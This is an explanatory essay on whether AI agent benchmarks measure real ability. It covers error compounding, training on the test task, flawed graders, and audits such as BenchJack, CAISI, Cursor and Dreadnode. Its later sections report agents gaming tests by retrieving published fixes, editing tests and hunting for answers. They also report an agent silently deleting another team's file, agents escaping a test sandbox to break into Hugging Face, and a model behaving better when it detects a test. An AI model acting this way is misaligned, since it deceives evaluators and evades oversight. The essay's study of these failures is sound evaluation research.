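None of this evidence concerns long tasks. The argument that short tests matter for those too is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives the number of steps that it completes half the time:

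n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 95% | about 14 |
| 99% | about 69 |
| 99.5% | about 138 |
| 99.9% | about 693 |

Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would look trivial on a leaderboard, but it extends that length from 69 steps to 138. The next doubling needs only another quarter of a point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that scores on short tasks can therefore seem to level off while the length of task that models can complete grows exponentially.

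The same formula applies to whole repairs. If failures were independent, the top agent on the SWE-bench Verified board, at 79.2%, would complete three repairs in a row about half the time, and an agent at 90% would complete six or seven. Real failures are not independent, since some bugs are much harder than others, but the example shows why a team might care about the last few percentage points.

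Compounding also magnifies errors in the score. If half of the gain from 99% to 99.5% came from memorised answers, the true accuracy would be 99.25%, and the agent would have a 50% chance of completing a task of about 92 steps, rather than 138.

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models fit this picture. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The instructions supplied all the knowledge and planning the task needed, so the experiment measured only whether the model could keep carrying out a simple plan. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

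All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. This supports the claim that models with almost equal short-task scores can differ greatly on longer tasks. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, though, while a model with a steady accuracy of 99% would have taken 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, so the formula's assumption of a constant p was wrong.

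One possible cause was the growing length of the text the model had to read, and another was that seeing its own mistakes led it to make more. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers, then checking whether the model updated the total correctly on turn 100. They counted an update as correct even if it started from a wrong total, so an earlier error could not lower the score just by carrying over into the total.

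When the record contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100. Even these models did worse as Sinha and colleagues inserted more errors. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. They also found it in more realistic agent benchmarks, including one on web shopping.

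Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers then gave leading reasoning models of 2025 many words at once and measured the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step had the same chance of success, these results would imply per-step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. Under that assumption, GPT-5 handled a list about 18 times as long as Gemini's with per-step accuracy less than 0.2 percentage points higher.

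This supports short tests less than it may appear to, because small differences in accuracy per step matter a great deal on long tasks, and a benchmark with a few hundred items cannot measure a difference of 0.2 points. The models in the first experiment were nearly tied on a single step, and only the longer runs showed a clear difference between them.

Sinha and colleagues say that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Real work has many possible actions and sometimes several correct plans. It also often lets an agent notice and undo a mistake, and in those cases the formula underestimates how well the agent will do.

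The formula is too optimistic if a long task includes kinds of steps that the short test leaves out. For example, a project might have 95 steps of the tested kind and 5 decisions of another kind, such as choosing which feature to drop. If the agent gets each decision right 80% of the time, raising its accuracy on the tested steps from 99% to 99.5% raises its chance of finishing the project from about 13% to 20%. Even perfect accuracy on the tested steps would raise it to only 33%, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. After that, the agent can improve only by getting better at the decisions, which the benchmark does not measure.

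### Models that have prepared for the test

The ImageNot comparison was fair partly because every design was trained on the same images. Language model developers choose their own training data, and Hardt himself warns that this threatens the rankings, because a worse model may score higher simply because its training prepared it better for the test.

Developers often choose training data with benchmarks in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that turns benchmark examples, with their answers, into documents and selects training text that resembles them. The makers of Llama 3 and Gemma chose their training data mixtures by testing alternatives on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such practices training on the test task. They consider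 this acceptable or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test answers, which everyone regards as cheating.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of training on material similar to a benchmark's questions, using 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models from after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

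To check this explanation, they gave the extra training to a group of older models and compared them with untreated copies. The trained models gained 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, close to the newer models' advantage. When both groups then received another round of the same training, the difference disappeared.

Newer models had become better at picking from a list of options but did not necessarily know more, and memorised answers were probably not the cause of their lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage in the usual format, where the model never sees the answers side by side and the grader checks which answer the model rates most likely. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to the other format cut their lead to less than a point.

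These results weaken the claim that rankings correct themselves. Before the extra training, the Qwen 1.5 models looked far better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models. Afterwards, all three families did about equally well for the computing power used to train them. The apparent gain since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of computing power shrank to about a sixth of its size. The advantage in multiple-choice skill also carried over to other multiple-choice tests, so later researchers who relied on such tests would not have filtered it out. But these are all short question-and-answer tests, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't examine whether the newer models were better at long tasks.

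Their remedy is to prepare every model equally before the test. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where training at high altitude gave runners an advantage and the organisers let everyone do it rather than ban it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training each model separately for each benchmark. On average, two benchmarks then agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from about 76% (Kendall's τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76). Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

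The extra training seems to reveal something already present in the models. Zhang and colleagues found that, for models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), how well a model predicted fresh text before the extra training was a good guide to its ranking afterwards. The text came from 2025 and the models were older, so they could not have memorised it.

Equal preparation is harder to arrange for agents. Zhang and colleagues tested only short tasks, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Many benchmarks have no training data, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to train their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers a way around the lack of training data: each model trains on one example, then practises on the benchmark's other questions before taking the test. This made the rankings on GSM8K and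 another mathematics benchmark much more similar, but testers still need to be able to train the model.

Equal preparation compares what models could do after further training, which is useful to someone choosing a model to adapt. But most customers, such as companies that rent an agent as it is, want to know how well it works now, and Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary testing for that.

Hardt also notes that adding weak models to popular leaderboards that combine many tasks can change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard averages ranks across three tasks, and model A beats model B on the first two but loses on the third. A wins, with ranks of 1, 1 and 2 against B's 2, 2 and 1. If two weak models then join, coming last on the first two tasks but finishing between B and A on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4. B's ranks stay the same, so B now wins, although neither A nor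 B has changed. Hardt concludes that the stable rankings of the ImageNet years do not extend to these leaderboards.

Agents can also do more during a test than image classifiers, which can only return a label. An agent may be able to search for the published solution or edit the files that decide whether it passes. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, has reported changes in model rankings linked to gaming. Training every model on the same practice tasks would not remove the advantage from gaming, because that advantage depends on what the test environment lets an agent do and how readily each agent does it.

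## The case that the fault lies in how tests are built

People who take the third position think most of the trouble with benchmarks comes from flaws in how the tests are built. For example, if an agent can edit the files that decide whether it passes, the simplest remedy is to put those files out of its reach. In their view, researchers and companies do little harm by chasing scores, as long as the only way to raise a score is to do the task. Mistakes in the tests often allow other ways at present, but the people who maintain the tests can correct them.

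### What a pass should mean

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that an agent can complete the tasks if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an agent if and only if the agent completed the task. A pass is good evidence of the ability only when both conditions hold.

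Task validity fails if a shortcut lets an agent finish without the ability being tested, or if a fault in the setup makes the task impossible. Outcome validity fails if the grader accepts wrong work or rejects correct work. In the blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, Daniel Kang, one of Zhu's co-authors, gives an example from WebArena, which tests whether agents can use websites. An agent asked for the duration of a route answered "45 + 8 minutes", and WebArena marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes.

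Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, whose 43 items also cover how openly a benchmark's makers report its weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and the makers of eight did not acknowledge design weaknesses.

τ-bench tests how an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. The agent should refuse some requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader then checks that the database has not changed. An agent that returns only empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, so it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

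The flaw made weak agents look closer to strong ones than they were. A weak agent could pass the refusal tasks by getting stuck, while an agent that correctly applied the airline's rules would have passed them anyway. The flaw therefore did not add 38 points to every airline score.

Other flaws made scores too low. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer, 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser broke because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. KernelBench, a test of writing programs for graphics processors, instead overstated the share of correct programs by 31 points because it varied the numbers in the test inputs but never their shape.

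Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. One of the benchmark's checks looked for a certain command in the database's log without confirming that the command had run. Correcting this and a second flaw reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points.

### Breaking tests on purpose

Going through a checklist by hand is slow, and new benchmarks appear every month. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated the work with a system called BenchJack. It directs a coding agent to look for ways of scoring highly on a benchmark without doing any of the tasks, in three stages:

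1. The agent reads the benchmark's code, lists the tasks, and maps every point at which the grader relies on something that a tested agent could influence.
2. It checks the code for eight known types of flaw and records the location and severity of each one it finds.
3. It writes a program that exploits the flaws, runs the program through the benchmark's official procedure, and revises it to raise the score. The program may use only the information and actions that a tested agent would have.

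The third stage makes the findings easy to verify, because if a program that solves nothing scores 100%, the flaw is clearly serious.

Five of the eight types of flaw involve poor separation between the agent and the grader. The two may run in the same environment, the agent may have access to the answers, or it may have permissions it does not need. The grader may also execute text that the agent wrote, or accept results that the agent could have altered. The other three types are AI judges that follow instructions hidden in an answer, text matching that is too loose, and gaps in the scoring logic.

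Wang and colleagues used a tool called BenchJack to find 219 distinct flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. Its programs got nearly perfect scores on nine of them. A similar tool that moogician described earlier produced 45 working exploits for 13 benchmarks. One exploit was for a task that requires fast C code, although the tests never ran the C functions.

Most of the 219 flaws that BenchJack identified affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. A maintainer could therefore fix dozens of single-task flaws and leave the benchmark as easy to exploit as before if the agent and the grader still shared an environment.

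Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round, nearly all the original exploits failed, but BenchJack then searched for new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena. Three rounds of repair brought that share from near 100% to under 10% on these four. It reached zero on OSWorld and WebArena, where BenchJack found no further exploits, though a more capable agent might still find some.

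The repairs to most of the other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, were easy to bypass. Wang and colleagues describe these benchmarks' flaws as "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone".

Some of these choices are not hard to undo. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) saves the changes an agent made to the code, applies them to a fresh copy and runs the tests there. Anything else the agent altered in its own environment, such as the program that runs the tests, no longer affects the grade.

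### How much repair changes the ranking

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Its makers took unusual care. According to jonathanpgabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, and the makers had an AI agent try to cheat on every one. Jonathanpgabor asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well the tests covered each task, and it gave 15 of them low ratings. Two of those tasks were fine and three were too specialised for jonathanpgabor to judge, but the other ten had real problems. In one, the official solution violated the task's instructions. The post proposed a Terminal-Bench 2.1 that would fix such errors.

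That version now exists. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe how they made it. One AI agent collected the task files, records of earlier runs and complaints from users. Another diagnosed the defect and drafted a repair, a third checked the diagnosis and ran the official solution, and human maintainers made the final decision. They repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had more than one kind of defect:

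- In 57% of the 28, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One test required the agent to leave a database file exactly as it was, which the instructions did not mention.
- In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website.
- In 29%, the limits on time, memory or other resources were too tight.

The human maintainers were necessary. The precision and recall that Buchanan and colleagues report imply that the automated process flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 needed repair, and missed another eight that also needed it. Even these figures overstate its accuracy, because its suggestions helped determine which tasks the maintainers repaired.

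Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. Some scores changed by as much as 12 points. The largest gains came from tasks on which agents had been producing valid solutions that the old tests rejected. But the order of the agents hardly changed. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's coefficient,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical and is about 0 if they are unrelated. Here it was 0.958, which for 19 agents corresponds to a typical move of about 1.6 places. No agent moved more than three.

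Part of the agreement comes from the 61 of 89 tasks that stayed the same. A shift of three places can also matter a great deal to a company whose agent is near the top. Repairs to other benchmarks have changed the rankings more. Kang reports that stronger tests changed the positions of 24% of the agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, in which corrections changed the ranking of methods.

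In one comparison, the time limit affected the result more than the defects did. With the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in a simpler one called Terminus-2. Most of the difference disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, because the simpler harness had mainly been slower. Fixing the defects cannot settle a comparison like this, because no single time limit is correct.

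The stable ranking makes the third position harder to defend, because it fits Hardt's view that rankings can hold up even when scores are wrong. Repairing the tests is more useful to people who rely on the score itself, for example to decide whether an agent is good enough for a job.

### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI is in that position, since it uses benchmark results in decisions about safety and deployment. It dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because models had memorised answers and partly because many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks. That is about 82 tasks, so about 16% of the whole benchmark is seriously flawed even if every unreviewed task is sound. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated an error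 rate of 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its SWE-bench page.

In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, required a function named get_annotation. The task description never mentioned this name, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy task described a single bug, but the human programmer had fixed three, and the tests checked all three.

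In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after auditing that benchmark too. A human-supervised automated process judged 200 of its 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI attributes the problem to building tasks from pull requests. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, often after a long discussion, rather than to define what every correct solution must do.

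Models must have passed some of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, because the best score had reached 80.3%, which is more than the share of sound tasks. Some broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work. In others, a model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out.

Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The 23 engineers they hired spent 404 hours on the review. If a description left out something that the tests checked, an engineer added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution, then wrote a solution from the new description, which went into the benchmark only if that solution passed.

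The best agent solved 638 of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%), which suggests that faulty tasks had caused many of the earlier failures. The engineers repaired the descriptions of 27 tasks, including 18 that no agent tested by Dan and colleagues had solved. After the repairs, all the leading agents solved 15 of those 18. The 99.4% score may still somewhat overstate the best agent's ability, because it could have seen the original code in training.

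A test on which the top agents score 99% cannot rank them, though it still separates weaker and cheaper agents. Dan and colleagues therefore also selected 51 harder tasks. Scores on these ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%, but they still did not separate the top four agents.

### Objections

An audit can show that agents could cheat on a benchmark without showing that any did. For one benchmark, *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) constructed 1,120 cases in which the grader could not distinguish a defect in a tool from correct behaviour, but it warns that this number does not measure how many tasks are affected in practice. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined what agents had done on SWE-Bench Pro and found confirmed gaming in 0% to 73% of the passed tasks they compared, depending on the model. BenchJack could exploit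 nearly all the tasks in the same benchmark. Its figures show how far gaming could inflate a score, and the actual inflation may be much smaller.

A second objection is that benchmarks are repaired too late, because a flaw that no agent uses today may still matter later. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, studied CORE-Bench Hard, whose 45 tasks ask agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts. Most had been hard to notice earlier because weaker agents did not get far enough to encounter them. By the time the benchmark had been corrected, the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%. Nadgir and colleagues argue that it remains useful for comparing cost and reliability, but its accuracy scores no longer distinguish the leaders.

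Repairs can also fail. Luo and colleagues found that blocking the route an agent had used to reach hidden information could leave another route open. They now run new agents on each repaired task and check how those agents passed. A benchmark maintainer who commented on jonathanpgabor's post pointed out that frequent repairs also cause a problem, because results are comparable over time only if the tasks stay fixed, and companies often withdraw old models before anyone can retest them.

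The delay may shrink, since better models are also better at finding flaws in benchmarks. OpenAI says that flaws are easier to detect now than they were a short time ago, and Dan and colleagues found 39 suspect tasks only by having strong agents attempt them and examining the failures. But if models can already solve nearly all of each benchmark by the time it is repaired, researchers will have to keep moving to new ones, which will have their own undiscovered flaws.

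The most important objection is that even a perfect test could favour methods that do not help on long tasks. Task validity depends on which ability the test's makers chose to measure, so a flawless set of fifteen-minute repairs would meet both of Zhu and colleagues' conditions, but the methods it favours might not help on a month-long project.

Repairing tests may even make them less like long tasks. The easiest way to make a task fair is to state every requirement that the tests check, as Dan and colleagues did for 119 tasks whose descriptions had left something out. If that is not possible, maintainers usually discard the task. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers who screened SWE-bench for OpenAI in 2024 discarded 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks they reviewed. But an engineer on a month-long project often starts with a vague request and has to find out what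 people want. An agent gets no practice at this if the description already states every requirement.

OpenAI's preferred alternative is to have experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the whole solution, as in its benchmark GDPval. Reviewers can judge work with no single correct form, while automatic tests handle such work badly. OpenAI calls this approach "resource-intensive", and the expense of grading was one reason researchers first turned to short, automatically graded tasks.

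## Are agents and their developers already gaming the tests?

Agents and their developers are already gaming the tests. The best evidence comes from transcripts, the full records of what agents read, wrote and did during a test, because they can show whether an agent used a flaw in the test, not only whether the flaw existed. Most known cases are reward hacking by a model that nobody had asked to game the test. In a few, the people who submitted the agent had given it answers. A company whose model looks up answers on its own may honestly believe that the model has improved, unlike a company that hides answers in its harness and knows that its method is worthless.

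### Looking up the fix

The fix for each SWE-bench Pro task is public, so an agent may be able to find it on the web or in the project's history. In 2026 Cursor measured how often this happens, as Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. A second AI agent read 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, running at maximum effort. This auditor saw the task and the transcript, but not whether the run had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix or worked out a fix itself.

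It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. In 57% of all transcripts, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's history. One agent came across a web page with the hidden tests and the official solution. Another obtained the hidden tests and copied the exact error text they required into its code.

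Cursor then reran the benchmark with these routes closed. It removed the project's history until grading and blocked network access except to download software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The drop is smaller than you might expect from the 63% figure. On 731 tasks, a score of 87.1% is about 637 successes, of which about 401 involved a retrieved fix. A drop of 14.1 points is about 103 tasks. If the agent had retrieved the fix in all of those lost tasks, it could have solved about three-quarters of the 401 without looking up the fix.

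The score of 73.0% may be somewhat wrong. Blocking the web also keeps an agent from reading documentation that any engineer would consult, which lowers the score. But the agent could still download packages, and a newer release of the same software can contain the fix, so the score could also be too high.

Two details limit how far the figures apply elsewhere. Cursor made some of its copies of the tasks before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later history from them. Agents would find fewer fixes in that history now, although the web was a much more common source. The size of the gap also depended on the instructions, because models tried to game the tests more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

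Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a model, Composer, that competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and it prefers benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But it probably was not trying to make its rivals look bad, because it published results in which Composer had the largest gap of any model on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain writes that Cursor does not treat Composer's ordinary score as reliable.

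### A changed ranking

Cursor made the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that covers several programming languages. It tested 18 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. The table shows seven of these, with scores before and after Cursor blocked access to the history and most of the web. The ranks are out of 18.

| Configuration | Open score | Rank | Closed score | Rank |
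|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.5% | 8 | 74.4% | 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 9 | 71.6% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 10 | 75.2% | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 15 | 76.1% | 8 |
| Opus 4.6 (high) | 76.1% | 16 | 75.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.3% | 18 | 74.2% | 15 |

When the agents could not access the answers, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last. The score of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort barely dropped, and it rose from 15th to eighth. A customer choosing between the two by their open scores would have picked Composer, which led by 2.8 points, but Opus 4.6 led by 4.5 points when neither could access the answers.

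Across all 18 configurations, Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings is 0.76, compared with 0.958 when Buchanan and colleagues repaired the faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The coefficient is probably lower here because available answers, like memorised ones, help some agents much more than others. This uneven benefit is a weak point in Hardt's argument about rankings.

The top of the ranking changed little, though. The same seven configurations, all versions of Opus 4.7 or 4.8, took the first seven places both times, and only two adjacent ones swapped places. The other 11 initially scored within about four points of one another, so small differences in gaming or chance could have reordered them.

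Gaming also exaggerated how fast models were improving. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points on the open test and by 6.0 on the closed one. Raising the effort of Opus 4.8 from high to maximum added 8.1 points on the open test but only 2.8 on the closed one. Both gains were real, but the open test overstated them by factors of about 2.5 and 2.9. GPT models generally had smaller gaps, between 1.1 and 3.8 points, so this pattern does not hold for every developer.

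### How common it is

Evaluators had noticed the problem well before Cursor's study. NIST, the US standards agency, recounts that in January 2025 METR saw models "attempting (often successfully) to get a higher score" by changing the tests or finding the reference answer. Later that year, METR described unusually high rates of reward hacking, especially by OpenAI's o3, on RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks. An engineer then tried to replicate this finding in a one-week training project, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*.

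CAISI, a centre within NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its older transcripts in late 2025 and found few cases of successful cheating. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule and could not have known that intent. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 used a published solution and one in which o3 did. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the code, and o4-mini passed the tests on five tasks without properly fixing the bug.

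Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, but no guess worked. Some models edited the tests in SWE-benchVerified, which did not help because the grader restores the tests before using them. CAISI warned that its search could have missed cases and that it had collected the transcripts for other purposes.

More recent audits of Cybench found higher rates of cheating. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. They also found the first known case on BountyBench, another security benchmark. The agent lacked software it needed, so it built a fake demonstration that passed the grader without attacking the real program.

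The security company Dreadnode reported a rate about ten times as high. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 of the Cybench puzzles and judged that 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. Only one model never cheated. Excluding the passes judged to be cheating lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

The gap between 3.4% and 37.1% comes partly from the set-up. Dreadnode gave every agent a web search tool, and its basic instructions did not forbid looking for solutions. A person with a search engine might well look for solutions too. The models Dreadnode tested were also newer than most of those in the earlier audits.

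Kouremetis's lower figure of 26.1% also underestimates what the models could do, because it counts every pass with signs of cheating as a failure. The same rule would cut Opus 4.8's score in Cursor's study from 87.1% to about 32%, but the model scored 73.0% without access to the answers. Rerunning the test with the answers removed takes more work than counting suspicious passes as failures, but it gives a much better estimate.

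Kouremetis's other experiments give clearer evidence of misbehaviour because the models were told what not to do. The strictest version listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. The share of attempts that involved cheating, successful or not, fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to than when given no such instruction.

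### Where models pick up the habit

A model that can access the fix during reinforcement learning can learn to look for it. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning method, reports that models retrieved existing solutions during training and during tests on SWE-bench Verified and another benchmark. Its developers then removed the leaked material and protected the test files.

In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe how a coding model learned to game a benchmark while Poolside was training it. Over one weekend, a training run for the company's Laguna M.1 model jumped by 20% on SWE-bench Pro. Its new score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team was suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. The model had learned to find the fix in the project's history.

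After Poolside removed the extra history, the agent looked for the project on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, it tried web archives and sites that distribute software packages, though not always successfully. The team could not cut off web access, because some tasks need it and searching is part of what people want from an agent. Telling the agent not to copy solutions reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

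Some of what Poolside saw was hard to classify. On a Terminal-Bench task about computer graphics, the agent found a small published program for a related problem and took ideas from it. Programmers do this all the time, and Adams and colleagues write that nobody can dismiss it outright as cheating.

This episode is the closest of these cases to the process that critics describe. An automatic procedure selected for score and produced a model that was much better at the benchmark but apparently not at anything else. But the selection lasted only a weekend, because people checked the result against other tests. Poolside also repaired the benchmarks before publishing its final results. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent benchmarks it used had been vulnerable, and that a review of the final runs found no significant reward hacking.

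Models can learn in training to search for a task's answer, and keep doing so even when there is none to find. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, had each model try 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects three times, with no network and no trace of the later fix. Nearly all the models searched for the answer at some point. They usually began honestly and searched only when they got stuck, looking first in the project's visible history, then in its underlying storage, and then across the rest of the computer. They seldom searched on the easier problems.

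Gui concludes that this is a shortcut learned from leaky training tasks. That fits what Poolside and *Maco-RL* observed, although Gui examined only the finished models, not their training. Some of the behaviour that Gui rates as most serious is also ambiguous, such as listing the software installed on the machine, which an honest engineer might do for other reasons. And because the searches found nothing, they show a tendency to game tests but did not raise any score.

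### The newest models

The studies above mostly cover models that their makers have since replaced. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking for current models, based on 25 scenarios that it ran repeatedly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of the tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

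These rates aren't comparable with Cursor's, because Gray Swan's scenarios cover more than looking up answers. In one of them, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The improvement at OpenAI is also recent. InternetUA notes that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

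A model may also behave better because it has realised that it is in a test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and told models, in one added line, that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's barely changed (57% to 53%). The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

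If the result holds, an agent's behaviour on benchmarks is a poor guide to how it will behave in real work. The scores themselves would be less inflated, since the model would stop gaming whenever it recognised a benchmark. But recognising a benchmark did not reliably stop Fable 5.2 from gaming it. Peralice also ran the model on a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with known flaws, raising the target so that the model could not easily reach it, and the model exploited the flaws.

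### People who submit agents

Terminal-Bench's maintainers distinguish reward hacking by models from cheating by submitters. They define reward hacking as a model exploiting a loophole, usually by finding a solution on the internet, and give that attempt a score of zero. If submitters alter the benchmark in their agent's favour or give the agent information about specific tasks, the maintainers call it cheating and take down the whole submission. They have published a list of incidents with the companies' comments.

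Two of the incidents involve OB-1, an agent from the company OpenBlock Labs. In September 2025, OB-1 seemed to have taken first place, but Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the company had set a 30-minute limit for every task. Most tasks allowed five minutes, so OB-1 had extra time on 75 of 80 tasks. OpenBlock Labs said it had not known that this was against the rules, and the maintainers believed it. The company resubmitted with the correct limits and OB-1 was first again by the next day, so the extra time had not decided the ranking.

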